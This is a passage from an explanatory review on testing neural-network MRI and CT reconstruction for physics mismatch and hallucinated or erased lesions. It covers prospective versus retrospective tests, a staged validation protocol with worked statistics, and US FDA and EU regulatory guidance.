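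Rajput, Weinmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Death by Retrospective Undersampling*, simulated this effect for a similar sequence. They trained an unrolled network on brain scans with four fifths of the data deleted. On test scans made the same way, it reached an SSIM of 0.990. On simulated scans that skipped the lines during acquisition, SSIM fell to 0.942 and the root-mean-square error rose about fourfold. They report that training on correctly simulated fast scans solved the problem. Their "prospective" data were also simulated, with perfectly uniform fields, so the result isolates the effect of the change in magnetization and excludes gradient errors. Sequences that keep the magnetization in a steady state should be much less affected.

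A prospective test therefore includes the faster scan's own gradient errors, signal changes and noise, but it can still miss an error that both scans share. For example, gradient nonlinearity would stretch the accelerated and complete images in the same way, so detecting it requires an object of known shape, such as the marker phantom on the MRI-Linac. A retrospective test misses even more errors, because its data and reference image come from the same measurements.

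Prospective tests are harder to carry out on people, who may move between the two scans, so Yu and colleagues left people out of their comparison. *Deep Separable Spatiotemporal Learning for Fast Dynamic Cardiac MRI* (2024) tested its network on an accelerated heart scan, but had no complete scan for comparison and judged three slices by eye. *Unsupervised patch-based dynamic MRI reconstruction using learnable tensor function* (2025) used complete scans of 29 volunteers for its retrospective test and a separate public dataset for its prospective one. A study of newborns, *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025), modelled how the signal changes during the scan but still simulated acceleration by deleting data afterwards. The readers who assessed its images found that the method rarely removed structures and occasionally added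 slight ones. The paper leaves a reader study of scans that were actually accelerated for later.

### What 263 studies measured

The review by Mai and colleagues covers 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and its evaluation, published between 1995 and 2026. Only 18 (6.8 percent) recorded both a fidelity score such as PSNR and an assessment by human readers on the same data. None reported a rank correlation between such a score and radiologists' diagnostic ratings. None used a model observer, an algorithm that measures how well a specified lesion can be detected in a set of images. However, the search did not include terms for these algorithms, so it could have missed studies that used them.

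The figure of 6.8 percent is a minimum, because the reviewers took most of their labels from titles, abstracts and index terms. They recorded a fidelity score in only 84 studies, and they call that count implausible as a description of practice. Correcting it would narrow the gap they found, although they argue it could only widen it. Of the 57 studies with human readers, 39 have no recorded fidelity score. If the full texts showed that all 39 had one, the share would rise to 21.7 percent.

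Human readers were also scarce in studies of generative methods, where the risk of hallucination was best known. Of 80 such studies, 31 mentioned hallucination or unstable fidelity, but only nine had readers. None of the 11 public datasets that the studies named was designed around acute stroke or bleeding, and a benchmark without acute lesions cannot test whether a method preserves them.

The review counts what researchers measured and does not estimate how often hospital systems fail. It describes one relevant clinical case, from a comparison of two-minute and ten-minute scan protocols. Two neuroradiologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 of 66 examinations. In the other, a possible tiny stroke was less visible on the two-minute scan. That scan also used thicker slices, so the reconstruction may not have been the cause.

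### How little a missing lesion changes PSNR

Mai and colleagues calculate how much PSNR falls when a reconstruction erases a lesion. Let f be the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and r the average squared error inside the lesion divided by the average squared error elsewhere. If r were 1, the error would be the same everywhere. Otherwise the overall squared error is 1 + f(r − 1) times as large, so PSNR falls by

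10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1)) decibels

Their main example is an infarct, an area of tissue killed by a blocked vessel, with a volume of 100 cubic millimetres. As a sphere it would be 5.8 mm wide, large enough to see on a typical scan. They assume a brain volume of 1.2 to 1.6 litres, a uniform error outside the lesion, and a typical error inside it ten times as large (r = 100). PSNR then falls by 0.027 to 0.036 decibels. A method that erased the infarct but had 1 percent less squared error everywhere else would score higher than one that preserved it.

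The result depends on r, whose value is assumed in the review, not measured. At a PSNR of 40 decibels, the typical error is 1 percent of peak brightness. If the infarct is brighter than its surroundings by 30 percent of the peak, erasing it makes r about 900 and lowers PSNR by 0.24 to 0.31 decibels. That is still far less than the 2.21-decibel difference between the two unrolled designs that Zhou and colleagues compared on unfamiliar scanners. Checks on small patches, such as sFRC, avoid averaging the error over the whole image.

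### What simulation can test

In a simulation, unlike in a patient scan, the developer knows the true image, can change one error at a time, and can test rare faults such as a failing detector without putting a patient at risk. Rajput and colleagues could isolate the effect of magnetization only because they controlled everything else.

Even a deliberate inverse crime can be useful. *Few-view single photon emission computed tomography (SPECT) reconstruction* (2012) generated data from its own models of the object and scanner, with 128 views and then with nine. This tested whether the algorithm could recover the object when every assumption was true, so a failure would have pointed to the algorithm or to a lack of data.

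A test for physics mismatch has to generate its data with a model that differs from the reconstruction's model in the ways a real scanner does. A CT simulation needs a range of X-ray energies, scatter and a slightly misplaced detector. An MRI simulation needs several coils, complex-valued signals, uneven fields and magnetization that responds to each pulse. It should also leave out the skipped lines from the start of the simulated scan. The object should not be built from the reconstruction's pixels. Frenklak and colleagues avoided this by creating their phantom directly in k-space.

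The software under test should receive only what a hospital would have, such as the nominal geometry and coil maps estimated from noisy calibration data. The size of each simulated error should come from measurements of real scanners. Repeating the test with the same object and noise but the correct forward model then shows how much of the image error the mismatch caused.

The simulator needs testing too. Rajput and colleagues used one that earlier work had checked against exact solutions, other simulators and measurements in people.

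## What should be shown before clinical use?

Before a hospital relies on a grey-box method, the developer should show that radiologists can do the intended task with its images, and how far a scanner can depart from the assumed physics before the images become inadequate for that task. No single test shows both. A simulation can vary the physics widely, but it includes only the errors that someone thought of. Unforeseen errors are included in a patient study, though only those of the scanners that took part.

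The sequence below is a proposal, not a legal requirement, and it starts with the cheapest tests.

| Stage | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written list of assumed physics, with tolerances | Which scanners and settings the method is meant for | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |
| 2. Sweeps that alter one parameter until the task fails | How much of a known error the method tolerates | Faults outside the sweep |
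| 3. Phantom scans | Correct positions and values in a known object | False anatomy, and errors that a living body causes |
| 4. Paired scans of patients | Agreement between the faster scan and a complete one | Errors that both scans share |
| 5. Reader study | That radiologists can do a stated task | Other tasks and rare failures |
| 6. Acceptance test at each hospital | That the installed scanner is within the tolerances | Anything that changes later |
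| 7. Monitoring | That the measured quantities have stayed within limits | Faults that leave those quantities unchanged |

### A sample protocol for a brain scan

Suppose a developer wants to release an unrolled network for fourfold accelerated brain MRI, so that radiologists can look for lesions at least 5 mm wide. The numbers in this protocol are illustrative, and a different task would need different ones.

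The written list gives a limit for each assumption. For example, if the scan has 1 mm pixels, a bandwidth of 200 Hz per pixel and a permitted displacement of 0.5 mm, the main field can be off by at most 100 Hz, or about 0.8 parts per million at 3 tesla. The error may be larger in tissue beside the air-filled sinuses, so the developer has to correct the displacement there or exclude the region from the claim. The list should also name the coils and the k-space trajectory, and say how far the patient may move after the coil calibration. It should state whether the scanner or the network's software corrects gradient distortion, because otherwise both or neither might do it. It should also specify the file format, because missing samples caused trouble in the 2020 fastMRI challenge.

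The sweeps then test whether those limits are safe. The developer takes k-space from complete scans, adds a small simulated lesion to half of them, deletes three quarters of the data, and gives the network a coil map whose error is increased step by step. A model observer can check thousands of the reconstructed images for the lesion. If the network estimates its own maps, the developer has to alter the data instead.

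The choice of score matters. In the two-coil example, a faulty map put a ghost of 6.7 in an empty pixel. Suppose a lesion raises that pixel from 0 to 10, the image noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the observer reports a lesion whenever the pixel exceeds 5. With the correct map, the observer finds 95 percent of lesions and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of healthy patients. With the faulty map, the false alarm rate rises to 71 percent.

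A forced-choice test would miss this. The observer in such a test sees one image with a lesion and one without, and picks the one that appears to have the lesion. The ghost brightens both images equally, so the observer is right 99 percent of the time with either map. The developer should therefore set the observer's threshold under the correct physics and keep it fixed during the sweep.

If the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is 10 percent, the map in this example can be wrong by no more than about 0.009. For the pair of coils with nearly identical sensitivities, the limit would be about 0.002, even if the noise in the image stayed the same. A tolerance found with one coil therefore does not apply to another. A learned network may also respond unevenly as an error grows, so the sweep has to test the whole network and continue until the task fails. Errors can also add up, so they need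 to be tested in pairs. Five kinds of error give ten pairs, and testing them takes computing time but no patients.

### Phantom scans

The FDA's *Submission of Premarket Notifications for Magnetic Resonance Diagnostic Devices* (2023) lists the usual bench tests for MRI: signal-to-noise ratio, geometric distortion in three orientations, image uniformity, slice thickness and spatial resolution. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), a US trade body, publishes standard methods for most of these tests, but manufacturers set the pass limits. The main international safety standard for MRI scanners, IEC 60601-2-33, does not cover any of these image-quality measures.

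These tests can reveal a stretched image or a weak coil. They reveal much less about a learned prior because, as Kc and colleagues explain, they were designed for linear systems and usually use simple objects such as disks, wires and bars. The American College of Radiology's accreditation phantoms are of this type. A network may reproduce a bar pattern perfectly and still add a nonexistent blood vessel to a brain image.

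In the sample protocol, the developer scans a marker phantom and vials with known relaxation times, then reconstructs the same raw data twice, once with the network and once with a conventional method that uses the same forward model. A marker that is out of place in both images suggests that the assumed physics is wrong. If it is out of place only in the network's image, the cause may be that the network was not trained on phantoms. For a T1 map, the developer should scan the vials at several transmit-field strengths, because a 5 percent limit on T1 error allows an error of only about 2.5 percent in the flip angle.

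### Paired scans of patients

In the next stage, each patient has a complete scan and an actual accelerated scan in the same session. The order is random because people tend to move more as a session goes on. Some patients also have the complete scan twice, and the difference between the two complete scans shows how much disagreement comes from noise and movement alone.

The sample protocol covers three manufacturers, two field strengths and two coils for each, which makes 12 combinations. Each combination uses a different scanner and includes 25 patients with a confirmed small lesion and 25 without, so the study needs 600 patients. The team records the software version for every scan and does not change the network during the study.

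The lesions have to be confirmed by something other than the complete scan, such as surgery, follow-up or another type of imaging. Otherwise an error common to both scans would count as agreement.

Paired scans are harder to justify in CT because the second scan exposes the patient to more radiation. A developer can imitate a lower dose by adding noise to full-dose data, but this doesn't change the spectrum, scatter or geometry. Testing for mismatches in those has to rely more on sweeps and on phantoms with bone-like and metal parts.

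### What to ask the readers

Readers should mark the lesions they find rather than say which image they prefer, because preferences are not very consistent. Mai and colleagues report agreement among the radiologists in the 2020 fastMRI challenge of 0.457 and 0.386, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They trace the practice of judging an image by how well an observer can perform a stated task with it to work that predates deep learning by decades and to Report 54 of the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements.

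In the sample study, several radiologists read both versions of each examination some weeks apart, in random order and without knowing which is which. The goal is to show that the faster scan finds at most 5 percentage points fewer lesions than the complete one. If the two scans disagree on 9 percent of lesions and are equally good overall, the number of patients with a lesion needed for an 80 percent chance of success is

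n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.09 / 0.05² ≈ 283

The 300 patients with lesions are therefore just enough for the overall comparison, but far too few for a separate comparison on each scanner.

Kc and colleagues point out that such studies cover only the task they test, while hallucinations vary and are often unpredictable. For example, a study of 5 mm lesions may not reveal a missing nerve bundle. Patch-based checks such as sFRC can direct the readers to other suspicious areas.

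### What zero failures means

Suppose the readers find no case in which the network erased a lesion. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent scans is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 scans this gives a limit of 2.95 percent, and 3/n is a good approximation when n is large. So a model with no failures in 100 scans could still fail on about 3 percent of future scans. A single failure would raise the limit to 4.7 percent.

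Which number to use as n depends on the kind of failure. The table applies the formula to the sample study, assuming no failures.

| Question | Independent units | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the network erase a lesion, across these 12 scanners? | 300 patients | 1.0% |
| How often does it do so on one particular scanner? | 25 patients | 11% |
| What share of similar scanners has a fault that makes it fail? | 12 scanners | 22% |

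The last row matters most for physics mismatch. An incorrect gradient correction affects every patient scanned on one machine, so scanning more patients there adds no information about other machines. Similarly, 100 slices from one patient are not 100 independent scans.

The limits also assume that the readers notice every failure. If they notice only 80 percent, the first limit rises from 1.0 to about 1.2 percent. All three limits apply only to the conditions in the study, so scans with an older software version or a different coil would need their own test.

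A study would need about 3,000 patients with lesions, and no failures among them, to show a failure rate below 0.1 percent. Few reader studies could be that large, so some of the evidence on rare failures has to come from monitoring after release.

### Acceptance, monitoring and repairs

Each hospital should repeat the phantom tests on its own scanner, using the installed software and settings. For example, distortion correction may be switched off at the hospital, which a test at the developer's laboratory would not reveal. The hospital should also scan perhaps ten patients both ways. Even if none of the ten scans fails, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate is 26 percent, so this step can catch only gross faults.

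The acceptance test also provides the baseline for monitoring. Suppose the average marker error is 0.40 mm and repeated tests vary with a standard deviation of 0.03 mm. An alarm set at 0.49 mm, three standard deviations above the average, would go off by chance about once in 740 tests. The software upgrade that raised one scanner's error to about 2 mm would have set it off at the next test.

A phantom can't reproduce faults that depend on a person, such as the field drift in the 50-millitesla scanner, which occurred only with someone inside. To help detect such faults, the software can record the residual, the calibration quality and the resonance frequency for every patient. An occasional complete scan adds a check on the images themselves.

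The longer the interval between tests, the more patients a fault can affect. At 15 patients a day, five days a week, up to 75 people could have faulty images before a weekly test detects the problem. If the hospital has kept their raw data, it can reconstruct the images again after finding the cause.

Changes to the scanner should trigger new tests. The FDA's MRI guidance lists the design changes that generally require a new submission from the manufacturer and the measurements that should support it. The last column gives a proposed additional test for learned reconstruction.

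| Change | Measurements in the FDA's guidance | Additional test |
|---|---|---|
| Main magnetic field | Signal-to-noise ratio, distortion, uniformity, evenness and stability of the field | Repeat the off-resonance sweep |
| Gradient system | Distortion, slice profile, acoustic noise | Measure the k-space trajectory and reconstruct the marker phantom with the network |
| New receive coil | Signal-to-noise ratio, uniformity, surface heating, safety of materials touching the patient | Repeat the coil-map sweep and the paired patient scans |

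The clearest gap is in the coil row, because a new coil could pass all four listed measurements and still produce sensitivity maps unlike any in the network's training data. In the challenge Beauferris and colleagues organised, reconstructions from an unfamiliar coil had higher PSNR but more changes to the anatomy.

A hospital that replaces a broken part with an identical one has not changed the design, so these submission rules would not normally apply. The hospital should still repeat the phantom test, since a new part can have slightly different timing or sensitivity.

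### US law and guidance

US law places MRI scanners in Class II, so before selling one, a manufacturer must submit a notification called a 510(k) to the FDA and obtain a finding of "substantial equivalence" to an existing device. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new 510(k). These steps are legal duties, but FDA guidance contains recommendations, and a manufacturer can meet the law in another way.

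Under the final MRI guidance, a manufacturer should submit sample clinical images from every pulse sequence on a new system, in addition to the bench tests, which need pass limits set in advance. Instead of images from every sequence, it can submit a small subset with a statement from a US board-certified radiologist that the images are good enough for diagnosis. Neither option is a strong test for hallucinations, because an image with a false structure can still look good enough for diagnosis. The manufacturer should also summarize the reconstruction method, and the guidance gives the Fourier transform and compressed sensing as examples.

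The FDA's final guidance *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022) applies to measurements such as T1 or tracer uptake. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Technical Performance Assessments of Quantitative Imaging*, manufacturers should specify how well the measurement performs, support that with data, and give users enough information to interpret the values. A useful specification for a T1 map would include the range of transmit fields over which the specified performance holds.

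The guidance closest to the sequence above is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft. It covers AI-enabled devices in general, so it is relevant to learned CT reconstruction as well as MRI. The FDA warns that models can learn features unique to particular scanners. It recommends testing on data from different sites than the training data, and gives three geographically diverse US sites as an example of enough. Three hospitals could own the same scanner model, but the FDA also asks for separate results by acquisition equipment.

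Several of its other recommendations also apply to physics mismatch. Manufacturers should list compatible equipment and acquisition protocols, and explain when users must calibrate the device and how to tell if a calibration is wrong. Where the risk justifies it, they should test robustness to foreseeable changes in the input. Where feasible, they should also assess repeatability, which they can do with phantoms, simulations or patient data. Manufacturers that use synthetic data should explain how they made the data and why it suits the purpose. Under the MRI guidance, computer models of radio-frequency heating should similarly come with validation and uncertainty data.

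Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* on October 2, 2026 that finalizing this draft was among the FDA's top priorities for the next 12 months. The draft had been on the agency's second-tier list for the previous fiscal year.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on planned updates to a network. An authorised plan lets a manufacturer make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan might cover retraining on more scans, with the tests and pass limits fixed beforehand. However, it covers changes that the manufacturer makes, so if the scanner drifts and the network stays the same, only monitoring will catch the mismatch.

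Diffusion reconstruction may eventually face further recommendations. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* quotes the discussion paper's definition, which requires generative methods to be "integral to the device's output or functionality". A diffusion sampler that produces the image seems to meet this definition. The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it sets no expectations for evidence.

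Outsiders can learn only part of what a manufacturer tested. Most US authorisations come with a public summary, and the draft AI guidance recommends that it describe the type of model, its limitations, the training and test data, and how the manufacturer kept those data separate. The draft does not recommend including the assumed forward model or its tolerances, so even if a summary follows it in full, a hospital might not be able to tell whether anyone had tested the network with a wrong coil map.

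### European duties

The EU Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their intended purpose. It also requires manufacturers to evaluate clinical evidence and keep monitoring devices after sale. These requirements set no numerical limits for coil maps, field errors or hallucinations.

The EU's AI Act will add requirements on risk management, data quality and robustness for high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices that need outside assessment. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these requirements to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

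### The cost of delay

Testing on this scale also disadvantages patients by delaying faster or lower-dose scans. Suppose a faster method cuts a brain scan from 20 minutes to 10, and changing patients takes another 10. In a ten-hour day, one scanner could then examine 30 people instead of 20. Over 250 working days, a one-year delay would mean 2,500 fewer examinations per scanner. The existing scan also has errors, since a longer scan gives the patient more time to move. In CT, patients would continue to receive the higher dose during the delay.

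The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device manufacturers among others, makes a broader version of this argument. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which concerns generative AI devices in general, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. But the Chamber also says that the calibration can be wrong "in either direction", and it supports basing risk assessment on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice.

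Most of the sequence is quick. The list and the sweeps need no new patients, and a phantom test takes a small part of a day. These stages also target physics mismatch most directly, so skipping them would save little time and remove much of the protection. Patients also cannot tell when the faster scan has harmed them by removing a lesion from the image.

The argument about delay is stronger for the 600-patient study, which is the slow part. A developer could start with fewer patients and release the method first for uses where missing a 5 mm lesion would matter less, such as measuring the size of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces. Hospitals could continue the paired study during normal use by adding a complete scan for a random sample of patients. This compromise is reasonable only if the method has passed the sweeps and phantom tests, each hospital keeps its raw data, and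 someone has the authority to switch the network off when a scanner is outside its tolerances.
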